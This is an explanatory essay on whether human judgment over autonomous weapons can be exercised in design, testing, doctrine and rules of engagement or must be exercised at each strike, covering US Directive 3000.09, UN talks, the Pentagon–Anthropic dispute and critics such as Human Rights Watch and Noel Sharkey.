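# Human judgment over the use of force: exercised in design and doctrine, or at each decision

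## Where people make choices before a weapon is used

In the United States, weapons that can find and attack targets on their own must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", under the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Other governments use similar language. In early September 2026 a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons adopted a report by consensus, and its members affirmed that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). In November a review conference gave the group another two years of work and left open whether any new rules will bind states, the Turkish broadcaster Anews reported.

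Much of the disagreement is about when people must exercise judgment. US officials hold that they can do so when they design and test a weapon, write the rules for its use and decide to deploy it. Critics answer that this may leave nobody judging the particular strike. The two sides have different decisions in mind. In advance authorization, a person decides that forces may attack when stated conditions are met, before anyone knows the particular target. In case-by-case approval, a person with information about one identified target decides whether to attack it.

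They disagree about when a general decision made early counts as a decision about a later case. An officer who signs an order on Monday has made a judgment, but whether she has judged Tuesday's strike depends on how much of Tuesday's situation she foresaw and what she told her forces to do about anything she did not foresee.

In a hypothetical attack, a commander sends four loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target and then dive on it, against air-defense radars. The authorization covers 400 square kilometers for six hours, and nobody has chosen a particular radar. Before launch, technicians set each munition's target profile, the sensor pattern that the weapon treats as a target. For these munitions, the profile could be a kind of radio signal. A false match is a person or object that fits the profile but is not a lawful or intended target, such as a civilian radar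 with a similar signal.

The example is invented, but the technology has existed for decades. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect and attack radar emitters from the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the US definition.

### Three categories of weapon

The Department of Defense sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still track objects, rank them, time the shot, and steer the final approach. Fire-and-forget missiles usually belong in this category. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, published in War on the Rocks, describes such a missile as carrying out a decision that a person has already made.

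Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In the operator-supervised kind, the operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the weapon goes ahead if the operator does nothing. Automated air defenses, a familiar example, can complete an engagement with no human action, though only within narrow operating limits and on parameters that a person set beforehand.

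The border between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a specific target group. The Department means a discrete set of potential targets, such as a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank does not qualify, so a weapon that attacks any tank of that model it finds is autonomous. The chair of the UN expert group made much the same distinction at the September session, according to an automatic United Nations transcript that is not an official record. The chair separated a grouping that military personnel have themselves determined from a class of objects within which the system chooses. An earlier draft from the group, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), states that a weapon can still count as autonomous when an operator has set the target's parameters. Under either approach, the commander in the invented case is using autonomous weapons, because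 she has chosen a class of object and an area, and the munitions will find the individual radars.

Operating procedures can change how a weapon is classified. Anduril, an American defense company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. Just Security notes that, by the chief executive's account in 2023, an operator still had to make the final call on each target, so forces ran a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows this because it depends on what the weapon "is intended" to engage. The UN chair said that what matters is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, so the same drone could be semi-autonomous under the US definition and still fall within the UN characterization.

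These American definitions may change. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. In mid-September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 text in its report on the hearing.

### Three legal duties

Whoever authorizes an attack must also comply with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), including the rule of distinction, which requires attacking only military targets. In the invented case, the munitions may strike an army's air-defense radar but not a radar that serves only civilian airliners.

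Proportionality is the duty to refrain from an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Attacking a radar truck in an empty field raises little difficulty. If the truck is parked beside an occupied apartment building, the commander has to weigh the likely deaths of residents against how much losing the radar would weaken the enemy's defenses, and may conclude that the attack cannot go ahead.

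Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to avoid or reduce civilian harm. For example, if a busy road runs past the places where the targeted radars usually stand, the commander might schedule the mission for hours when the road is empty.

People can fulfill some of these duties much earlier than others. Engineers can build part of distinction into a target profile years ahead, because a military radar's signal changes slowly and they can study it. Proportionality is harder to settle early, since it depends on who happens to be near the target, and a radar's signal doesn't show that. A person can take precautions at almost any stage. In its August 2026 working paper on the UN draft, the International Committee of the Red Cross singled out a proposed ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires (ICRC, 2026).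 Under that ban, the commander in the invented case would need to know enough about the 400 square kilometers to say what the munitions might hit there.

### From the drawing board to the strike

A United Nations report on military AI calls for a "whole-of-life approach", with points of intervention from design to decommissioning. States have not fully adopted this approach in the talks on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch reports that the expert group's final text no longer contains its earlier references to design and development.

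**Design.** Engineers, and the officials who set their requirements, choose the sensor, the warhead, the possible target profiles and how an operator can call off an attack. They know what class of object the weapon is for and what that object looks like to a sensor, but not where or in which war anyone will use the weapon. Some of their choices still bind everyone who makes decisions about the weapon later. Under the US directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further input from an operator. The commander's limits of six hours and 400 square kilometers have little effect unless the munitions were built to stay within them.

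**Testing.** Test engineers run the weapon against targets, decoys and jamming, and in the larger US programs an independent director of operational testing judges whether the trials were realistic enough. They learn how often the weapon did what its operators wanted under the conditions they thought to include, but they can't test it against what an enemy invents later. They also decide how much error to accept. The Department of Defense defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, and adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. The person who approves that level judges a rate of error without considering any particular strike.

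**Weapon review.** Lawyers then examine whether forces could lawfully use the weapon at all. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to do this for new weapons. The United States has not ratified the protocol but requires legal reviews under its own policy. Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding. Reviewers have the design, the test results and a description of the intended use, but they cannot rule on a strike that has not happened. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), notes that in a network of sensors and launchers, the part that identifies a target and the part that attacks it can change with circumstances, so it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination makes up the system. Reviewers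 may also have little time. A US memorandum of September 2026 calls for lawyers to complete reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the required information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

**Doctrine** is a military's written account of how its forces should plan and fight. Staff officers in the armed services and the joint staff write it, along with more detailed procedures and training for each weapon. By this stage they know how the weapon performs and how opponents are likely to operate, but not which opponent they will face or on what terrain. The procedures they write can affect how a weapon is classified. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when the operator can no longer choose the target. The US directive still classes these missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures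 that make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the seeker's field of view when it switches on. Whether the missile attacks the target the operator chose therefore depends on the procedure being sound and the crew following it.

**Rules of engagement.** These orders state when, where, against whom and how forces may use force in an operation. Political leaders and senior commanders issue them with legal advice. This is the first stage in the sequence at which the people deciding know the actual enemy and country. They can put a city off limits or require a higher commander's consent for some kinds of target, but they do not know where a mobile radar will park on a given night. The invented authorization is a smaller decision of this sort. It specifies a kind of target, a place and a period, but not the individual radars.

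**Target selection.** With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator or planning staff selects the target or group of targets, usually from reconnaissance that is minutes or hours old. With an autonomous weapon, software selects targets by comparing sensor readings with the target profile, and no person needs to be involved.

People and software reportedly divided the targeting choices in a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. Human operators directed the drone towards the station, and onboard software then selected the specific object to hit, apparently propane tanks, according to a New York Times investigation summarized in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit* (2026). The finding rests on wreckage and the judgment of experts who examined it, so it is not certain.

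**Launch.** The commander who orders the launch has more recent information than the people who made the earlier choices, including intelligence on the enemy, the weather, and perhaps a report of civilians moving through the area. If the weapon is autonomous, she may still not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

Even a commander who has picked her targets can lose them before her weapons arrive. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. At launch, the formation looks like a specific target group, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation, and Just Security suggests that doing so would arguably break the link to the original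 human choice. For the commander with the four munitions, the gap between her decision and any strike is wider, because she never had a formation to target and the search may go on for hours.

**The moment before impact.** If the weapon has a working radio link, an operator may be able to watch the final approach and stop the attack. Only this person can see the actual target in its surroundings and notice a bus that has just pulled up beside it. But the view may be poor and the time short. Military Times reported that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified at a congressional hearing in September 2026 that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. If jamming has cut the link, or the designers never provided one, no operator can make this decision. In the invented case, the order to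 launch would then be the last human decision about any of the radars, and a munition might dive on one of them nearly six hours later.

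## The official position: judgment can be exercised before the strike

US policy would permit the attack in the invented case if people did their work properly at the earlier stages, even though nobody looks at a radar before a munition dives on it. The Department of Defense set this policy in Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which it first issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive's central sentence, on appropriate levels of human judgment, is a rule about how engineers design a weapon. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorize, direct or operate the weapon to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Neither provision requires a person to approve each target.

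The directive's glossary defines neither "human judgment" nor "appropriate", and the US government defends the open wording. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN expert group, states that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a single weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 reissue to reporters, said that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. He called the update "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

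### What people must do before a weapon enters service

The directive leaves open how human judgment applies to individual strikes, so most of its requirements concern earlier work. Engineers must verify the hardware and software, and testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive opponent and look for unanticipated behavior. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that technicians can reprogram it quickly on new data. Changes made after initial operational testing must be tested too, and the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that require further testing.

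The armed services must also write procedures and doctrine for the weapon and certify that its operators are trained to exercise judgment. The controls must make clear which actions the machine will take and which the operator must take. Commanders in the field may use the weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing, doctrine and approval.

This last rule connects a strike to the decisions that came before it. If testers had tried the radar-hunting munitions only over open desert, a commander who sent them over a city would be relying on evidence that does not cover her attack, and would arguably be breaking the directive.

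### The senior review

Some autonomous weapons need additional approval from senior Pentagon officials. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

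At the development stage, these officials check that the design would let commanders exercise judgment when forces use the weapon as planners expect, and that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, the officials want to see test results under realistic conditions, adequate training and procedures, a finished legal review, a plan for monitoring the weapon in service, and proof that technicians can correct unintended behavior in time. They approve a weapon for a kind of mission and do not consider particular attacks.

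Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships, aircraft and vehicles with people aboard, against attacks that arrive very fast or in very large numbers, and that engage only equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by engaging only equipment;
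- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

None of these exemptions covers an autonomous weapon that attacks people. They also don't cover the four munitions in the invented case, which search for targets and do not defend anything nearby. Senior officials would therefore have had to approve those munitions before development and again before fielding.

Because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on intended use, a drone that could select its own targets may avoid the review. A commander who later wants to let it select them must first get the senior officials' approval. That safeguard relies on commanders treating a change of mode as a change of weapon, although in practice the change may only involve a setting.

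In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver does not cover the separate testing requirements or the law of war, so the weapon would still need tests and a legal review.

It is hard to tell how much effect the senior review has had. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the directive had not yet required any weapon to go through it. The outlet thought that either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or officials had waived the review for those that did. After the directive was reissued in 2023, the outlet still could not tell whether any weapon had gone through the review. The spokesperson's statement is old and is weak evidence about the weapons of 2026. But it means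 that for at least the directive's first six years, nobody outside the Pentagon could point to a case in which senior officials had decided what an "appropriate" level of judgment was for a real weapon.

The directive also leaves out mines, cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. Whether targeting software belongs in the last category is now disputed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. A House bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

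### Why the United States separates judgment from control

The 2018 working paper explains the reasoning behind the directive most fully. For the United States, the main question about machines in war is whether they do what commanders and operators intend. It wants to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that nobody meant to attack, or collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

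On this view, human control over a weapon is one way to carry out an intention, and sometimes a poor one. An operator may control every function of a weapon and still exercise little judgment if he presses a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike. Automation can improve judgment by taking over routine tasks so the operator has more time to understand the situation. It can also prevent accidents. The US Air Force has a system that takes control of an aircraft about to fly into the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

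The example of the reflexive operator is a good argument against treating a button press as proof of judgment, but it supports the US conclusion less well. It shows only that a person can approve each strike without exercising judgment, not that a decision made hours earlier contains more of it. The aircraft example is also limited. No pilot wants to hit the ground, so the software has nothing to weigh, but when a weapon finds a radar beside a clinic, a person might well decide either to strike or to hold back.

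The case is stronger for defensive weapons. The Phalanx gun, the Aegis system and the Patriot missile system all have autonomous functions that help target incoming missiles and other projectiles, and the United States points out that a machine can do this faster and more accurately than a human gunner. It concludes that less human involvement can sometimes be more appropriate, and it expects such situations to become more common as the technology improves. "Appropriate" therefore sets no minimum, and the level of human involvement that satisfies the directive can fall as machines get better.

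The same paper also discusses accidents in which Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. The United States concludes that such failures often come from operator error, which better training and closer adherence to doctrine could prevent. Here too, its remedy for bad firing decisions is more preparation.

The United States describes the directive's wording as a "deliberate decision to permit" weapons whose programming makes "decisions" related to targeting. It puts "decisions" in quotation marks and does not claim that the machine applies the law. A person can apply the law in advance by choosing where the machine may act and what it may react to. In the paper's first example, forces confine a weapon to an enemy headquarters complex that is entirely a lawful target, so using the weapon there resembles shelling the complex with artillery. In the second, a sensor responds only to signals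 that civilian objects do not generally produce, such as those of certain enemy radars, so the person who chooses the signal has already done much of what is needed to distinguish military from civilian objects.

Both examples depend on facts that a person can establish beforehand and that will probably still hold when the weapon arrives. But the United States accepts that even an attack on an authorized target can count as unintended if the situation has changed significantly since the authorization, for instance because the two sides have agreed to a ceasefire. An advance authorization can therefore lose its authority before it expires. The directive requires a weapon to stop or request instructions at its commander's limits, but this offers little protection in the invented case. If a ceasefire began in the second hour, a munition without a radio link could not receive the news and could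 go on attacking until the sixth.

The argument about judgment and control has also shaped US diplomacy. At the UN talks in April 2018, delegations proposed human control, supervision, oversight or judgment as the standard. The United States objected that the term "human control" could obscure the real difficulties. It also opposed writing best practices into new international standards, because fast-moving technology could soon make them obsolete. The expert group's September 2026 report nevertheless affirmed both control and judgment.

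The directive's own history weakens the point about obsolescence. The Pentagon wrote general standards in 2012, and an official described their first full revision, a decade later, as no major change. Broad rules about testing, time limits and training evidently last. The US objection is stronger against detailed technical requirements, which could become outdated quickly and would be much harder to amend in a treaty than in a directive.

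### Attacking targets that the commander does not know

Two years after the working paper, the *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) described what a lawful advance authorization might involve, separating three uses of autonomy. Autonomous functions can help a weapon hit a target that a person has already chosen, as in a homing missile. Software can help a person decide what to attack. A weapon can also select and engage targets that the commander did not know of when she activated it, the use that troubles critics.

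The United States proposed that the expert group recognize this last use as consistent with international humanitarian law, under conditions that follow the three legal duties. These were draft conclusions offered to other governments, so they are evidence of how the United States reads the law but are not binding.

The commander can satisfy the rule of distinction in two ways. She can use the weapon in an area that is itself a military objective, or she can aim it at a class of military targets that it identifies reliably enough. The United States gives the example of an active protection system, which shoots down projectiles heading for a vehicle, for the second way. In the invented case, the 400 square kilometers contain roads and probably villages, so the area as a whole is not a lawful target. The commander has to rely on the target profile, and therefore on whatever the testers learned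 about how often it produces false matches.

Proportionality requires her to estimate the expected civilian harm before launch, using all the relevant information available. Applied to the invented case, the US list would have her consider:

- which civilians and civilian objects will be in the area during the six hours;
- how well the munitions select military radars and leave other things alone;
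- what the warhead would do to people near a radar;
- how many military radars are likely to be there;
- how much her precautions would reduce the danger.

The number of real targets is easy to overlook, but it can determine whether using a weapon is acceptable or reckless, even when the weapon's error rate stays the same. If the enemy has switched off most of its radars, the munitions will find few real targets, and a larger share of what they attack will be false matches.

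The commander weighs the expected harm against the military advantage, which the United States defines broadly to include protecting the commander's own forces, diverting the enemy's resources and attention, and changing where enemy units move. A munition that never hits anything might still count as useful because it kept the enemy's radars silent. This breadth makes the balance harder to check, since a commander can nearly always claim some advantage. The precautions on the US list are more concrete, and include warning civilian air or sea traffic, monitoring the weapon while it operates, and using mechanisms that destroy or disable it if it finds no target. But the United States says only that precautions "may include" these steps, so monitoring is optional where it is not feasible.

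According to the 2020 paper, designers, developers, officials who authorize purchases, commanders and operators also each remain responsible for their own decisions under the law of war, and using a machine excuses none of them. Investigators must judge each decision by the information its maker had at the time. Unintended harm to civilians from a malfunction is not in itself a violation. Each of these rules is reasonable on its own, but together they mean that a strike can kill civilians even though everyone involved decided responsibly based on what they knew.

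### The dispute with Anthropic over who sets the limits

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a contract dispute over who may restrict a weapon in advance. The Pentagon had ordered companies supplying it with AI models to accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic refused to drop its contract's restrictions on mass surveillance within the United States and on fully autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's actions against the company in February and March as coercive and unprecedented.

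Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons may prove critical to national defense but that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to power them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The company was otherwise reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies for the Pentagon. The Pentagon is not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon, according to the same report, so the two sides were arguing about permission for future uses.

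The administration set out its wider reasoning in June in NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum on AI in national security. It orders agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which US forces depend. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they may grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum's stated aim is to protect troops and the constitutional chain of command. This is a serious argument even for those who share Anthropic's doubts about the technology, because a supplier that can withhold a system in wartime has a say over military operations that no voter or commander gave it.

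Anthropic and the Pentagon both hold that an autonomous weapon's reliability should be established before it is used. Anthropic did not claim that a person must approve every strike forever, and the directive bars the Pentagon from fielding an autonomous weapon until tests have shown that it works. The two sides disagree about who is entitled to say that the evidence is still insufficient, and about whether a supplier's refusal should bind a military that has reached a different view.

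A standard of "any lawful use" also gives less protection than it might seem to. The directive does not prohibit any category of autonomous weapon. The reviews it requires are Department policy, which the deputy secretary can waive and the Department can rewrite. A company that accepts the standard is relying on the law of war and on whatever Pentagon policy is in force when the military uses the model.

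### Revising the directive and the targeting doctrine

NSPM-11 required an update to Directive 3000.09 by September 3, 90 days after President Trump signed the memorandum. No public confirmation of a new version seems to have appeared by early December. Anyone drafting an authorization should check the Department's official list of directives before relying on the 2023 wording, because the memorandum also calls for a review of the directive every year.

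The memorandum describes the update only in general terms. The update should have the military adopt AI deliberately and preserve the chain of command, while following the administration's policy of faster adoption. Commanders remain accountable for the legal use of AI at every level. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment." It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A supervisor who watches a weapon and can recall it would meet that definition without having judged any target. If the Pentagon replaced the directive's language of judgment with the memorandum's vocabulary, the standard would be easier to test but would require less of the people who decide.

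The military's doctrine on targeting had already moved in that direction. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised version without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public, and NDTV published the Bloomberg report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. According to the chapter, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require US forces to adopt completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them.

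Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the Department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. This statement and the chapter can both be true, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter concerns the future. The statement also covers only "critical" decisions, a term the official did not define, and only AI, which may leave out older automation such as the defensive systems in the 2018 working paper.

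The directive does not require a human in the loop, so the Pentagon could move operators from initiating actions to monitoring them without amending the directive, as long as the weapons passed the senior review or fell under an exemption or waiver. The assurance that a person takes part in every strike therefore depends on current practice and on the limits of current weapons.

The Pentagon is meanwhile building an organization to use such weapons in much larger numbers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and a November memo set its start date as October 1, 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's backers want it to have powers like those of an armed service. The 2023 directive makes the services and Special Operations Command responsible for testing weapons,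 writing procedures and certifying operators. A new command with similar powers could make many of the early judgments the US position relies on, while also having to get drones to the troops quickly.

Pressure for speed already affects those judgments. Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone weapons tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and it allows interim approvals when tests suggest that the danger is low or manageable, according to ExecutiveGov. This makes some sense for drone defense, because the people exposed by a slow approval are often US troops under attack. The memo keeps the existing rules on using the weapons but shortens the time lawyers and safety officials have to exercise the judgment those rules depend on.

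In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey on how such early work goes in practice. It covered officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment, and six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.

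The sample was small, at ten projects out of more than 300. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding, so a project could depart from them without breaking the directive. But the directive requires monitoring for the weapons it covers, and a project official who does not know whether monitoring will happen cannot be planning for it. The Pentagon office that helps teach staff these principles had authority to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three posts, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

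## The objection: approval loses its content

More staff and stricter testing would meet most of the complaints in the auditors' survey. They would not satisfy the critics of advance authorization, who think something would still be missing if every tester, lawyer and staff officer did the early work perfectly. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To judge a use of force, a person has to weigh the facts of that particular case.
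2. The people who design a weapon, test it and write its rules do not have those facts.
3. So they have not judged that use of force, whatever they approved.

If nobody judges it later either, people may die in a strike that no one ever considered.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, makes this argument against the US directive. In its 2023 review, it objects that the directive neither defines "appropriate" nor makes clear who decides what is appropriate. In an earlier statement to the UN expert group, Human Rights Watch (2018) argued that weighing civilian harm against military advantage takes human judgment, which programming could not replace because nobody can prepare a machine for every complex scenario it may meet.

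The Red Cross holds a more qualified view. CNA (2018), a nonprofit American research organization that does work for the US Navy, reports that the Red Cross thinks people can exercise control when they develop a weapon, when they activate it and while it operates. But the Red Cross thinks they would probably still need some control at the end, by firing the weapon themselves or being able to call off the attack.

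The roboticist Noel Sharkey asks for more in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). He wants the commander or operator to be fully aware of the target area when a specific attack begins, to be able to notice what has changed since planning, and to have time to deliberate and a means of stopping the attack. The philosopher Peter Asaro reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) summarizes an argument Asaro and Sharkey share, that a weapon attacking unsupervised in an unstructured environment is outside "meaningful human control", the phrase most critics use for their standard. Their reason is that such a weapon cannot follow the reasoning the law requires or adapt when morally relevant facts change.

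### What it takes to have judged a strike

Nobody who uses force has all the facts. A pilot who attacks a tank does not know the driver's name, and no one thinks she needs to. The argument is more plausible if it concerns only facts that could change the decision, such as whether a family is sleeping beside a radar truck.

Even with that narrowing, the argument is about more than results. Devitt gives the example of a soldier who takes a man for a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating him. The man is a civilian, but the aid group also treats fighters, so the soldier is right by luck. In the invented case, the four munitions might destroy four military radars and hurt nobody. If the commander had no grounds for thinking people would stay clear of the radars, she was lucky too, and the good outcome would not show that she had judged the strikes well.

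The claim that early decision-makers lack the facts is partly true. The engineers know the radar's signal better than any operator will, and the commander knows roughly where the enemy is. The facts they lack are mostly about each target's surroundings. Human Rights Watch noticed a related change in the directive. The 2012 edition defined an unintended engagement as force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target, while the 2023 edition refers to force used *against* such people or objects. Human Rights Watch fears that testers could now pass a weapon that hits the right target and harms everyone around it. A Pentagon official replied that the new wording was meant to broaden the definition. The 2018 US working paper counted excessive collateral damage as unintended. Under the narrower reading, however, a munition that always found a military radar would have a perfect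 record, even if half the radars stood beside apartment buildings.

The argument wrongly infers from missing facts that judgment is missing too. People can judge a kind of case, and their judgment carries over to each instance that does not differ in a way that matters. For example, a patient who signs an advance directive refusing resuscitation has made a decision about an emergency she cannot date or describe. Devitt has since used this as a model for weapons. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describe her proposal for "advance control directives", which would set out tightly bounded actions that an autonomous system may take across a range of scenarios.

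The comparison also shows where such decisions fail. The patient may have pictured a slow decline from cancer, and the emergency may be an allergic reaction that a doctor could reverse in minutes. A doctor or relative then has to ask what she would have wanted. When a munition is over the 400 square kilometers, nobody is there to ask what the commander would have wanted. The commander has judged the strikes that resemble those she provided for, but the objection is right about the others.

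She can be responsible for a strike without having judged it. Hepworth and colleagues trace responsibility through the chain of human decisions behind a weapon's deployment, but that does not show she judged the strike. A dog's owner, for example, can be responsible for a bite he never considered.

### Orders to soldiers and orders to machines

Commanders have always delegated. A general who orders a company to hold a bridge does not approve each shot, and few people would say that the company fights without human judgment. Many Western armies have made this a principle, called mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the result she wants, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this relationship to machines, because a weapon that needs constant supervision is useless when the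 enemy jams its radio link, and the supervision removes much of the speed that made the weapon worth having.

But a general order works because the soldier who receives it adds his own judgment. Devitt recounts a story from the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre, whose sniper team in Afghanistan watched a little girl with a herd of goats circle their position and report it to the Taliban by radio. A weapon built to attack whatever the law allowed might have killed her. Scharre and his companions had no order to spare a child who was helping the enemy, but they did not consider shooting her.

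Hepworth and colleagues partly concede the difference. They compare the principles of mission command in several Western armies and, drawing on earlier work, mark how far each could apply to a machine. They judge that acceptance of risk could apply but mutual trust could not, and they give shared understanding, the commander's intent and disciplined initiative a "Yes and No". They add, much as critics do, that the more complex the environment, the more likely a machine is to misread what the commander wanted.

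Artillery is a closer precedent than the infantry company because a shell, like these munitions, does not interpret anything. Gunners fire at a place, and someone may walk into it before the shell lands. For most of history, Devitt writes, people have treated such deaths as terrible but not immoral, because the gunners did their best with what they knew. She adds that control over a projectile depends on how long it takes to arrive and what can change in that time. A shell takes about a minute, while the munitions in the invented case can search for six hours, and the commander did not choose where they will come down. The precedent covers a weapon launched at a known spot for a short flight, and it gets weaker as the search gets longer and wider.

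Some legal defenders of autonomous weapons also rely on a fresh decision. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that states could lawfully use such weapons in many situations if they followed steps like NATO's and if people still decided when and how to use them in the conditions of the moment. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* argues that the law already obliges attackers to gather information about the place, the target and the weapon's effects, and that a commander ultimately decides based on that information. Both support a well-informed launch decision, but neither shows that design and doctrine would be enough without one.

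### Approval by reflex

The US government's best reply applies the objection to case-by-case approval, using the example of an operator who approves strikes by reflex. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) quote this example in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* as evidence that the United States distinguishes judgment built into a weapon's design from direct control by an operator.

Sharkey agrees that approval can become a reflex. He divides human control into five levels and rejects three, including one that requires a person to approve every attack.

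| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person has time to deliberate |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
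| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

Sharkey's reason comes from psychology. People think automatically by default, and automatic thinking suppresses doubt, favors whatever someone has just suggested and ignores missing evidence. An operator who sees a man firing a rifle may assume he is a fighter, when looking around would show that he is a herdsman shooting at a wolf. Sharkey cites an experiment by Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former Navy fighter pilot, on software for managing Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it became significantly less accurate.

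Cummings herself draws a different lesson in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), arguing that people who must decide under time pressure, with too much information and lives at stake, are very far from having meaningful control. She thinks the most meaningful control over an offensive weapon comes from deciding beforehand which targets to attack and under what conditions. A senior person would certify that the target is legitimate, and engineers would prove that the weapon can identify it better than a human would in similar circumstances.

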